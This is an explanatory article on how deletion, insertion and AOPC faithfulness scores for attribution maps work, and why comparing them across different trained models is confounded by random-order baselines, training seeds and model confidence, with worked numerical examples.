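# Comparing the faithfulness of different trained models under one attribution method

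## Attribution maps and the deletion and insertion scores

An attribution method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. These parts are called features. In an image they are pixels or patches, and in a text they are words or fragments of words, known as tokens. All the numbers for one input form an attribution map, which for images is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. People use these maps to find out, for instance, whether a network that labels photographs of cows responds to the animal or to the grass it stands on.

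An attribution map may not accurately describe the model. Deletion and insertion scores are a standard way to check. An evaluator removes or restores parts of the input in the order the map ranks them and records how the output changes. Most studies use the scores to rank several attribution methods on one model. Others use one method to compare several trained models, for example to learn whether training a network to withstand deliberately misleading inputs also makes its maps more accurate. Whether this second comparison is meaningful depends on how the scores work.

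### What makes a map faithful

Most of these models are classifiers, which compute a real number called a logit for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a class therefore depends on the logits of every other class too, and it flattens out near 0 and 1, whereas a logit has no upper limit. Below, $f(x)$ is the logit or probability of one class on input $x$, depending on which the evaluator tracks.

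*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents what the model does on a particular input. Its running example is consumer credit. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and if it takes those reasons from an unfaithful map, the applicant gets the wrong ones. For images, *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) says that the importance a map gives to a region should agree with that region's actual influence on the output.

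Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, is how convincing an explanation is to a human. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it so that an explanation can be fully plausible even when it is unfaithful and the model is wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who see the highlights will do better at their task because highlighted punctuation reveals the model's errors, but the highlighted text has nothing to do with the model's output in either case. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

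A common way to grade a heatmap is to check whether it falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the network labels the picture "car" partly because of the road, a faithful map will highlight the road and score lower on this test as a result.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. A map reduces a complicated function to one number per feature, so it will misrepresent the function on some input, and a single counterexample proves very little. Researchers therefore want a score for how faithful a map is, and that score has to convey more than a pass or fail result would.

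### Five attribution methods

A handful of methods recur in comparisons between models.

The **vanilla gradient** is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, usually with the sign dropped. It measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the pixel, which can differ a lot from what the pixel contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, but the gradient at $x=2$ is zero because the function is flat from $x=1$ onward.

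**Integrated Gradients** is their repair. It adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Integrated Gradients also depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical maps. Several sets of axioms uniquely determine the method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the path in advance, so the straight-line path is still an assumption.

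**Grad-CAM** works on convolutional networks, which process an image through stacks of small filters. Each filter at a chosen layer produces a grid of activations. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its activations, sums the weighted grids into a coarse map, and stretches the map to the size of the image. The map's quality depends heavily on the chosen layer.

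**Attention rollout** is for transformers, which pass information between tokens (for images, patches) through attention weights. It averages the weights within each layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the connection that carries each token forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers' matrices together. Each patch's score is the entry in the resulting matrix that links it to the final classification token. The calculation doesn't use the class, so an image's maps for "cow" and "grass" are identical.

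**RISE** needs no access to the network's internals. It hides random portions of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average class score over the masked images in which that pixel was visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the convolutional network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. RISE builds its map by much the same operation that the deletion and insertion scores use to test one.

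### Deletion and insertion, step by step

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two scores under these names. The deletion score goes as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map and sort the features from the highest score to the lowest. This ranking is the removal order.
2. Record the model's output on the intact input.
3. Overwrite the top-ranked features with a fill value, run the model on the altered input, and record the output for the same class.
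4. Carry on down the ranking until nothing of the original is left.
5. Plot the outputs against the fraction removed and take the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the features that matter at the top, the output collapses early and the area under the curve is small, so a lower deletion score counts as more faithful. For the insertion score, the evaluator starts from an input in which the fill value has replaced every feature, restores the features from the top of the ranking down, and again takes the area. A good map brings the output back quickly, so a higher insertion score is better. Both scores use only the ranking of the attributions, not their sizes, so two maps that rank the features identically get identical scores.

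The evaluator has to make several choices, including the fill value. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because the edges of a region restored on a plain canvas can resemble an object. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch "balloon". Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that the choice of fill value changed which attribution method scored best, even on a linear model.

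Protocols also differ in step size and in where they stop. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a forerunner of the deletion score that overwrites squares of 9 by 9 pixels and stops after 100 of them, with 15.7% of the image replaced. Petsiuk and colleagues continue to the last pixel, so scores from the two protocols are not comparable.

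The target class is normally the one the model predicts on the intact input, and it stays fixed for the whole curve even if the prediction changes partway through. This choice doesn't require correct labels, and it lets the evaluator test explanations of wrong predictions as well as correct ones. The score $f$ can be a probability or a logit. When a model is very confident, its logit can drop considerably before its probability changes noticeably, so the same removals can produce quite differently shaped curves for the two.

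Deletion and insertion test the model in different regions of input space. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it in the early steps, while insertion starts from an artificial image far away. The paper argues that the two scores favour different methods because spread-out maps bring in secondary evidence early, which raises their insertion scores. RISE accordingly does well on insertion, while the paper's own method leads on deletion.

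### AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Work on text mostly reports the same kind of measurement in another form, the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Samek and colleagues introduced it as an average over a whole set of images. For a single input with $N$ features, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it as

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1:i})\right]$$

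where $x_{\setminus 1:i}$ is the input with the first $i$ features of the removal order taken out. In words, it is the average drop in output over all the removal steps.

Comprehensiveness is the AOPC from removing the most important features first, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC from removing the least important features first, and lower is better because removing features with low attribution should not reduce the model's output.

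*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, follows earlier work by Yu and colleagues on both measures, and its definitions look a little different from the ones above. It defines comprehensiveness as the drop in probability after deleting a selected set of words, and sufficiency as the drop after keeping only those words. This version of sufficiency agrees with the one above because removing the least important words first leaves exactly the top-ranked words at every step. To get a single figure for a map that scores every word, *ERASER* averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens rather than removing them one at a time.

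Since $f(x)$ is the same in every term of the sum, AOPC equals $f(x)$ minus the average output along the deletion curve. Comprehensiveness is therefore $f(x)$ minus the deletion score, apart from differences in how the end points of the curve are counted. Sufficiency is related to the insertion score in the same way, provided both use the same fill value. Reporting the area over the curve instead of the area under it doesn't change the ranking of methods on one model and one input, where $f(x)$ is constant, but it can change a comparison across models, where $f(x)$ varies.

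The benchmark's results also measure the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues scored maps from the same movie-review classifier by their agreement with words that human annotators had marked, and by comprehensiveness. Raw attention weights agreed best with the annotators, at 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses around one input. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for words in random order.

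### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "a warm funny film" a 0.05 probability of being positive when a mask token replaces each of the four words. Each word, when present, adds a fixed amount to that probability: 0.50 for "funny", 0.25 for "warm", 0.05 for "film" and nothing for "a". The output is therefore 0.85 on the intact review. A correct map ranks the words in the order "funny", "warm", "film", "a", and the worst possible map ranks them in reverse.

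| Words removed | Output, correct order | Output, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion score of about 0.24 for the correct order and 0.66 for the reversed one. For AOPC, the drops under the correct order are 0.50, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.80, which average 0.7125. Under the reversed order they are 0, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80, which average 0.2875. The correct map therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.7125 and a sufficiency of 0.2875, and these values are swapped for the reversed map. A random order gets 0.5 on average.

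Smaller ranking errors lower the AOPC less. Swapping "funny" and "warm" lowers it from 0.7125 to 0.65, while swapping "film" and "a" lowers it only to 0.70. This is reasonable for a test of rankings on one model. However, 0.7125 is the highest score any map can get here, so even the correct map does not score 1. Another model would have a different maximum and minimum, even on the same four words.

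### What a score belongs to

In the example, each word contributes independently, so it is clear what "the correct map" means. When features interact, the best map can depend on the measure. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20 on the intact input. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. A map consisting of those four numbers predicts the effect of single removals with zero error. But removing its top two features together lowers the output by 14, whereas removing features 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19, because either of them can nearly make up for the loss of the other. A map with features 3 and 4 at the top therefore scores best on comprehensiveness, and a third map, with features 2 and 3 at the top, scores best on sufficiency.

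They argue that an attribution map has no single definite meaning. It can be read to mean that the output depends on the top features, that those features are enough to produce the output, or that the map's values predict how much the output will change. All three readings concern accuracy about the model, but they can conflict. A good deletion score supports the first reading and a good insertion score supports the second, but neither measures faithfulness in general. Anyone who reports only one score has therefore chosen a reading, knowingly or not.

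More importantly for comparing models, a score depends on the model, the method, the fill value and the input together, because every term in these formulas is the model's output on an input altered according to the map's ranking and the fill value. DeYoung and colleagues write that their measures "score a particular token ordering under a model", and they also report results for random orderings because the numbers depend on the underlying model. Samek and colleagues say the area between their two curves (most relevant first and least relevant first) reflects the heatmap method, the classifier and the way of removing information. Comparing methods on one model works because everything except the method is held fixed. Even then, Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between a bad method, a misbehaving model and an artefact of the altered inputs,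 so they turned to axioms.

In the RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues scored four attribution methods on both ResNet50 and VGG16. All four had better insertion scores on ResNet50 but better deletion scores on VGG16. RISE, for example, gets 0.727 on ResNet50 and 0.666 on VGG16 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.108 and 0.098 for deletion, where lower is better. The researchers remarked that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect of the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion.

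## Why hold the method fixed and vary the model

Scores for several methods on several models fit into a table with one row per model and one column per method. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) published enough scores to fill one in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They trained four classifiers on IMDB movie reviews, each on top of a different pretrained transformer: BERT, RoBERTa, and their smaller versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Their score, infidelity, is closely related to the deletion score, and lower is better. It is the percentage of tokens they had to overwrite with an "unknown word" token, most important first, before the predicted class changed.

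| Model | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46 | 45 | 39 | 10 | 58 |
| RoBERTa | 53 | 52 | 47 | 19 | 58 |
| DistilBERT | 52 | 52 | 46 | 11 | 63 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 50 | 48 | 47 | 13 | 66 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. SHAP runs the model on many copies of the text with different subsets of tokens overwritten, and estimates each token's average effect from the results.

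Each row compares methods on one model, and SHAP produces the most faithful maps in every row. A column compares models under one method. In the SHAP column, BERT ranks first and RoBERTa last, although all four classifiers have similar accuracy (92% to 95%). Conclusions about models drawn from a column are much less clearly justified than conclusions about methods drawn from a row.

### Reasons to vary the model

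The most practical reason is to choose a model to deploy. A lender or hospital that has to explain its decisions may have several candidates of about equal accuracy, and more faithful attribution maps would be a good reason to prefer one of them. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) object to the usual practice of training the strongest classifier first and adding a heatmap afterwards, as if the explanation method worked equally well on any model.

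Researchers also want to know whether a training technique improves explanations. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compared AOPC across models. Five tested training strategies, two taught models to explain themselves, one proposed a self-explanatory architecture, and three examined explanation methods in different settings, such as on unfamiliar data. In a typical example, Yoo and Qi (2021) reported that training on deliberately misleading inputs raised faithfulness scores. They also reported lower scores for RoBERTa than for BERT, and suggested that RoBERTa might be the less interpretable model. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) discusses their paper at length.

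Some models are designed to be explainable, such as BagNet, an image classifier that adds up evidence from small patches. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, cite the growing number of these designs as a reason to want a score that works across models. These designs are promoted as more explainable than ordinary networks, so a test of that claim has to include some ordinary networks.

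*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) argues that attribution methods applied after training rely on properties the model isn't guaranteed to have. Ordinary training rewards a model for correct predictions, not for responding sensibly when a token is missing or for being so nearly linear that a gradient predicts the effect of a large change. The paper, from the company Guide Labs, therefore splits faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement means that the attribution scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how much the output changes when someone alters the input. Validity means that training covered those altered inputs. Guide Labs trained its own model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text with a random share of its tokens masked, so its training covered masked inputs. The same procedure (mask one token and record the change in the logit) can therefore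 be valid on Steerling-8B and invalid on a conventional model.

If this is right, people who want guaranteed faithful maps should look for better models as well as better methods. But much of this conclusion follows from defining validity as coverage by training, which only training can provide. Madsen and colleagues accept that a method applied after training can succeed on an ordinary model, though without a guarantee. Whether training on masked text makes attributions better predict the model's behaviour is an empirical question, and answering it requires applying the same method to two models, one trained on masked text and one not.

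### What cancels on one model

If two attribution methods are applied to the same model and input, their deletion curves have the same output when the input is intact and when it is fully overwritten. Every point in between is a value of the same function $f$. The methods differ only in their removal order, so any difference in score comes from that order. If the models differ, $f$ differs too.

Random removal orders help to separate the two effects. Let $C(f,A)$ be the average comprehensiveness of method $A$ on model $f$, let $R(f)$ be the average when the removal order is random, and let $G(f,A) = C(f,A) - R(f)$ be the method's gain over random. Then

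$$C(f_1,A) - C(f_2,A) = \big[G(f_1,A) - G(f_2,A)\big] + \big[R(f_1) - R(f_2)\big].$$

If both scores come from one model, the last bracket is zero and the difference between the scores equals the difference in gains. If they come from different models, the bracket usually isn't zero. Computing it doesn't require an attribution map, and its value doesn't depend on how good the method is, so it carries no information about the attributions.

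When a lower score is better, a method's gain is the random-order score minus the method's score. In the SHAP column, BERT scores 10 and DistilRoBERTa scores 13. But DistilRoBERTa's predictions take longer to change under any order. When tokens are overwritten at random, it takes 66% of them to change the prediction, against 58% for BERT. SHAP's gain is therefore 48 points on BERT and 53 on DistilRoBERTa. BERT leads by 3 points because its random-order score is 8 points lower, which outweighs its 5-point smaller gain. With Integrated Gradients, BERT leads by 8 points, all from the difference in random-order scores.

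In a more extreme case from the same paper, Zafar and colleagues replaced the trained classification layers with random ones, keeping the pretrained transformer underneath. On a dataset of short biographies, where the task is to name the person's profession out of 28, accuracy fell from 86% to between 1% and 3%. SHAP's infidelity improved on all four models, falling from 14 or 15 to between 7 and 11. These scores alone would rank the networks with random classification layers above the trained ones. But infidelity under random orders fell much further, from around 50 to between 21 and 32, so SHAP's gain over random shrank from at least 34 points to at most 21.

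Zafar and colleagues count it as a failure that the methods beat random order on an untrained model at all. That seems too harsh, because an untrained network still computes some function of its tokens, and a faithful method should find the tokens that function depends on. The failure here is in the raw comparison between the two networks.

The random-order term can be large for images too. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which introduces a classifier of crop diseases, reports an insertion score of 0.932 for the better of two attribution methods and 0.902 for random order, yet concludes that the highlighted region is enough to support the decision. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a lower score for Grad-CAM, 0.888, but only 0.605 for random order. *AgroVisNet* therefore has the higher insertion score but about a tenth of the gain over random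 order (0.030 against 0.283). These numbers can't be used to rank the two models, because the tasks and images differ.

Explanations made of reasoning steps have a similar problem. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared selected steps with random selections of the same size. In one test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the selected steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat only 19% of the random selections, because removing almost anything ruined the output. In 53 of 120 such tests, raw comprehensiveness or sufficiency led to a different verdict than the comparison with random selections, and in 49 of those 53 the raw score gave the more favorable verdict.

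Subtracting the random-order score isn't a complete correction, however. Dividing by it instead puts BERT ahead again, because SHAP needs 17% as many tokens as random order on BERT and 20% as many on DistilRoBERTa. The decomposition identifies a part of the difference that has nothing to do with the maps, but it doesn't determine whether to compare the gains as differences or as ratios.

### Three claims that need different evidence

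People who compare models tend to slide between three claims.

**This method is more faithful on model 1 than on model 2.** This is the most modest claim, and it compares two cells in one column. It requires identical settings for the method and a score that the models' other differences don't distort. BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB come close to a clean comparison because their random-order scores both happen to be 58. SHAP's 9-point advantage on BERT is therefore entirely a difference in gain over random order, though the two models' scores may still differ in scale.

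Results from one attribution method aren't enough to show that Model 1 is more faithfully explained in general. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight attribution methods on several convolutional networks. When they compared the rankings for two networks trained on the same dataset, the rank correlation exceeded 0.8 in only 2 of 18 cases. A method that does well on one network may do badly on another, so its score can't stand in for the scores of other methods.

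Hesse and colleagues count a model as better if it scores higher on most attribution methods. They admit that this rule is slightly imprecise, since nobody can test every method, but argue that the trends in their data are clear enough for this not to matter. However, the methods aren't independent. Eleven of the 23 they evaluate are versions of Integrated Gradients or the simpler Input×Gradient, with added smoothing, another reference input or the signs removed, so a model that scores well on one of these will probably score well on several. Someone who will only deploy one method may also care more about the best score in each row than about the majority.

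Any fault in the underlying score also affects the rule. On IMDB, BERT has better raw infidelity than DistilRoBERTa under all four methods, so it wins under the rule. But when the models are compared by gain over random, DistilRoBERTa wins on three methods and ties on the fourth. A claim that one model is more faithful "in general" also has to hold across datasets. BERT beats RoBERTa with every method on movie reviews but loses to it with every method on financial headlines, where the random-order scores are again nearly equal (72 and 71).

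A faithfulness score alone cannot establish that **Model 1 is more interpretable**, because interpretability involves what a person can understand. A map may faithfully describe a model that relies on hundreds of features in ways that nobody can follow. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable, but want it measured separately so that it doesn't affect the faithfulness score. Basu and Chakraborty tested three language models on about 400 examples each and found no detectable correlation between faithfulness and agreement with words that human annotators had marked. Agreement with annotators isn't the same as being understandable, but the result gives little reason to expect that a more faithfully explained model will look more sensible to people. Yoo and Qi's suggestion about RoBERTa was a claim of this third kind, and their evidence for it was masking scores.

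### Three positions on masking scores

Researchers who have examined the problem agree that raw scores can mislead across models, but they disagree about the remedy.

Crothers and colleagues consider masking scores meaningful for ranking explanations of one model but "not appropriate" for comparing models, because heavily masked texts are unlike anything in the training data and each model responds to them differently. They propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking", which may even be undesirable. If an inoffensive comment doesn't become toxic when a few words are masked, a classifier should keep its prediction, but doing so lowers its score.

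Edin and colleagues think the comparison between models can be fixed. They attribute the problem to differences between models in the best and worst achievable AOPC, so they rescale each score to its model's achievable range and call the result NAOPC. In their experiments, this often changed the order of the models but mostly preserved the order of the methods within each model, as one would expect if the distortion comes from the model and largely cancels when methods are compared on the same model.

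Hesse and colleagues argue that incremental deletion can't compare models, because its score can change when only the confidence of a model's outputs changes. They would rather replace the score with IDSDS, which deletes one patch at a time and checks only whether the attributions rank the patches correctly, on models that have learned to handle missing patches.

Rescaling helps if the fault lies in the scale, but not if it lies in the altered inputs. The ends of the reachable range are themselves outputs on masked inputs, so if those outputs are arbitrary, the normalized score is too. Single deletions avoid most of the heavily damaged inputs but miss interactions, such as two features that can stand in for each other. Edin and colleagues suspect correlation-based measures of this weakness. A year before IDSDS appeared, Crothers and colleagues raised another concern about tests of this type.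 Perturbing features one by one is itself a way of explaining a model, so the test may only check one explanation against another.

### A controlled comparison

Whichever score one picks, everything apart from the model should stay the same, and this is harder than it sounds.

- **Data and examples.** The models should have the same training data, and the evaluator should score them on the same test inputs.
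- **Target rule.** If the target is each model's own prediction, two models that disagree about an image get explanations for different classes. The evaluator can restrict the test to inputs on which they agree, or fix the target to the correct label. Either choice should apply to every model.
- **Fill value.** An identical fill value may not exist. Edin and colleagues replaced words with a mask token, but GPT-2 has none, so for that model they used the token that marks the end of a text.
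- **Method settings.** Petsiuk and colleagues gave RISE twice as many masks on ResNet50 as on VGG16, so part of the difference between those two models may reflect the effort spent on the maps. Tuning a method separately for each model causes the same problem if one model gets a more thorough search.
- **Training seeds.** A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A comparison between types of model needs several trained models of each type.

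People skip the last item most often, probably because it takes the most compute. It matters because a claim such as "robust training makes maps more faithful" is about a training procedure, and each trained model is a single outcome of that procedure. Testing one model on a thousand images gives a precise score for that model but doesn't show how much the score would change if the procedure were run again.

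Suppose a researcher trains three models with a standard procedure and three with a robust one, then scores each model on 1,000 images. Higher scores are better, and scores for individual images have a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Procedure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Robust | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

If the researcher had trained only the first pair, robust training would appear better by 0.05. Treating the images as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25^2/1000} \approx 0.011$, so the difference is more than four standard errors and looks decisive. With only the second pair, the standard procedure would appear better just as decisively. Pooling all 3,000 images per procedure doesn't help, because the difference is then 0.02 with an apparent standard error of 0.006, which still looks significant.

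The correct calculation uses six numbers, one per trained model. The standard deviations between seeds are 0.03 and 0.04, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.03^2/3 + 0.04^2/3} \approx 0.029$. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.10, so the experiment hasn't shown which procedure is better. Scoring a million images per model would barely narrow the interval.

A text classifier usually starts from a pretrained model, which has its own random seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers a bootstrap procedure that accounts for the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the limited test data together. Checkpoints saved from one run can't replace models trained from different seeds. Duan and colleagues found that their method rankings hardly changed over the second half of a training run, but those checkpoints all descend from the same initial weights.

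None of this applies to someone choosing between two finished models. They are asking only about those two models, so the test images are the right unit of analysis.

### Do scores change from seed to seed?

Crothers and colleagues write that identical architectures with comparable accuracy can get dramatically different faithfulness scores depending on their initialization, citing Zafar and colleagues. But the cited experiment measured how much two models' attribution maps overlap, not how faithful they are. For each of four transformers and four datasets, Zafar and colleagues trained two classifiers that differed only in the random initial weights of the final layers. The two gave the same prediction on 88% to 98% of test inputs. For those inputs, the researchers took the top quarter of tokens from each attribution map and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either.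 The averages ranged from 35% to 82%, depending on the method, model and dataset. In one film review of about twenty words, the two top sets had six tokens each and shared only "at" and "yarn".

So the *maps* differed. The paper gives infidelity scores for the first trained model and the untrained one, but not for the second trained model. Its maps could have been just as faithful as the first model's.

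Different maps do not mean that the method has failed, because the two classifiers agree only on the label of most intact reviews. Zafar and colleagues describe them as almost functionally equivalent, and base the test on the principle behind Integrated Gradients that networks with identical outputs on every input should get identical maps, which is a far stronger condition. If a review praises a film in five different phrases, two models can rely on different ones and reach the same verdict, and faithful maps of them *should* then differ. Zafar and colleagues mention this redundancy as a possible cause. Agreement between maps also depends on the size of the features. The follow-up *More Than Words* (2021) used SHAP to score whole sentences instead of tokens, and the top quarter was identical for two BERT seeds in 53% of IMDB reviews. Some of that improvement is probably because a review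 has far fewer sentences than tokens.

Later work on images found that scores change little between seeds. Jia and colleagues found that the mean deletion score had a standard deviation below 0.02 across seeds, and Hesse and colleagues found almost identical IDSDS rankings. Edin and colleagues argue that even models differing only in their seed need normalized scores, but the twelve models they tested differ in architecture or training data, so they did not test this claim.

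These findings are compatible with the unstable maps. Each map is tested only against its own model, so the average score over hundreds of inputs can stay the same while the individual maps change. A standard deviation of 0.02 hardly matters when the difference between architectures is 0.2, but it could easily obscure a gain of 0.03 from a new training technique. A stable average is also of limited help to an applicant who wants to know why a lender turned them down, because two equally accurate models with equal faithfulness scores may still yield different explanations.

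## How a model's confidence changes its scores

A model that tends to give high probabilities will also tend to have high deletion and insertion curves, whatever the quality of its attribution maps. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, measured this effect on ten convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Five were trained normally, and the other five had the same architectures but were trained on deliberately misleading images, which made them much less confident. On images that both versions classified correctly, the normally trained ResNet50 gave an average probability of 0.89 and its counterpart 0.56.

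Across the ten networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. The ordinary networks did better on insertion, and the others did better on deletion. For one photograph of a pay phone, two versions of the GoogLeNet network produced heatmaps that looked much the same, yet each version beat the other on one of the two scores. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare models whose confidence differs.

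A correlation across ten networks doesn't prove that confidence causes the difference, because the unusual training changed much else about them. The same correlation also appears within a single model, though. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, scored maps from one fixed pedestrian detector on two sets of driving footage. The deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the detector's initial output on one set and 0.70 on the other. Differences between models can't explain these correlations, but confident detections may also come from easier images. Isolating the effect of confidence requires changing only the model's confidence.

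### Temperature scaling

Engineers routinely make such a change to calibrate models. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that modern networks are often miscalibrated, and that model capacity, normalization and regularization all strongly affect calibration. People also want to compare these design choices for their effect on explanations.

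The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ is its probability. A temperature $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 spreads them apart. Engineers usually choose the $T$ that maximises the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out data. In *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022), Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy applied temperature scaling to a VGG16 network that classified small photographs into 100 classes with 68% accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.04.

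Dividing every logit by the same temperature $T$ doesn't change which one is largest, so the predictions stay the same. It also divides the gradient of each logit by $T$ everywhere, which leaves the ranking of the features intact. Vanilla gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM therefore produce the same removal order at every temperature when they explain the logit. Methods that explain the probability can produce different orders at different temperatures. RISE, for example, averages probabilities over masked images, and temperature changes some of those probabilities more than others.

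### Two models that differ only in temperature

Suppose a classifier has two classes. The probability of the target class then depends only on its margin $m$, the target's logit minus the other class's logit:

$$p = \sigma(m/T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

An evaluator removes the features in four equal steps, and the margin goes from 4 to 2, 1, 0 and 0.

| Share removed | Margin at $T=1$ | Probability, $T=1$ | Probability, $T=2$ |
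|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The deletion score is 0.713 at $T=1$ and 0.636 at $T=2$, so the less confident model looks more faithful. If the margin goes from 0 to 2, 3, 4 and 4 as the features return, the insertion scores are 0.889 at $T=1$ and 0.780 at $T=2$, so the less confident model looks less faithful. Both models have the same map, and removing a feature has the same effect inside both networks. The higher temperature only pulls every probability above 0.5 down towards 0.5. This lowers both curves, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score.

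The same deletion curves can rank two models in opposite orders, depending on how the curves are summarized. The AOPC, which is the average drop from the initial output, is 0.329 at $T=1$ and 0.292 at $T=2$. Higher AOPC is better, so the confident model scores better on this measure. A researcher who reports comprehensiveness and one who reports the deletion score would therefore disagree about which model is better explained.

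### Rescaling the curves

Rescaling each curve to start at 1 and end at 0 does not close the gap between the models. The area becomes (0.713 − 0.5)/(0.982 − 0.5) = 0.442 for the first model and (0.636 − 0.5)/(0.881 − 0.5) = 0.357 for the second. The curves now match at both ends, but they still differ in between because the sigmoid function $\sigma$ is not a straight line. After the first step, the margin has halved in both models, but the probability has covered only 21% of its total fall in the confident model, compared with 39% in the other.

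Scafarto and colleagues instead divide each curve by its starting value. The resulting areas here, 0.726 and 0.722, are close only by coincidence. The area is 0.778 at $T=0.5$ and 0.787 at $T=4$, so the score first improves and then worsens as the same model becomes less confident.

Another option is to compare each curve with one from a random removal order. Suppose a random order takes the margin through 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its deletion score is 0.826 at $T=1$ and 0.715 at $T=2$. Dividing the map's score by the random one gives 0.863 and 0.889, which puts the confident model ahead. Subtracting the map's score from the random one also favors the confident model, with a gain of 0.113 against 0.079. Both corrections replace the less confident model's spurious advantage with a spurious advantage for the confident model.

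Rescaling the margins removes the effect of $T$ here. The margins at $T=2$ are 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, exactly half of those at $T=1$, so after rescaling both curves are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, with an area of 0.3125.

| Deletion score computed from | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | Looks more faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.713 | 0.636 | $T=2$ |
| Probabilities divided by starting value | 0.726 | 0.722 | $T=2$, barely |
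| Probabilities rescaled by both endpoints | 0.442 | 0.357 | $T=2$ |
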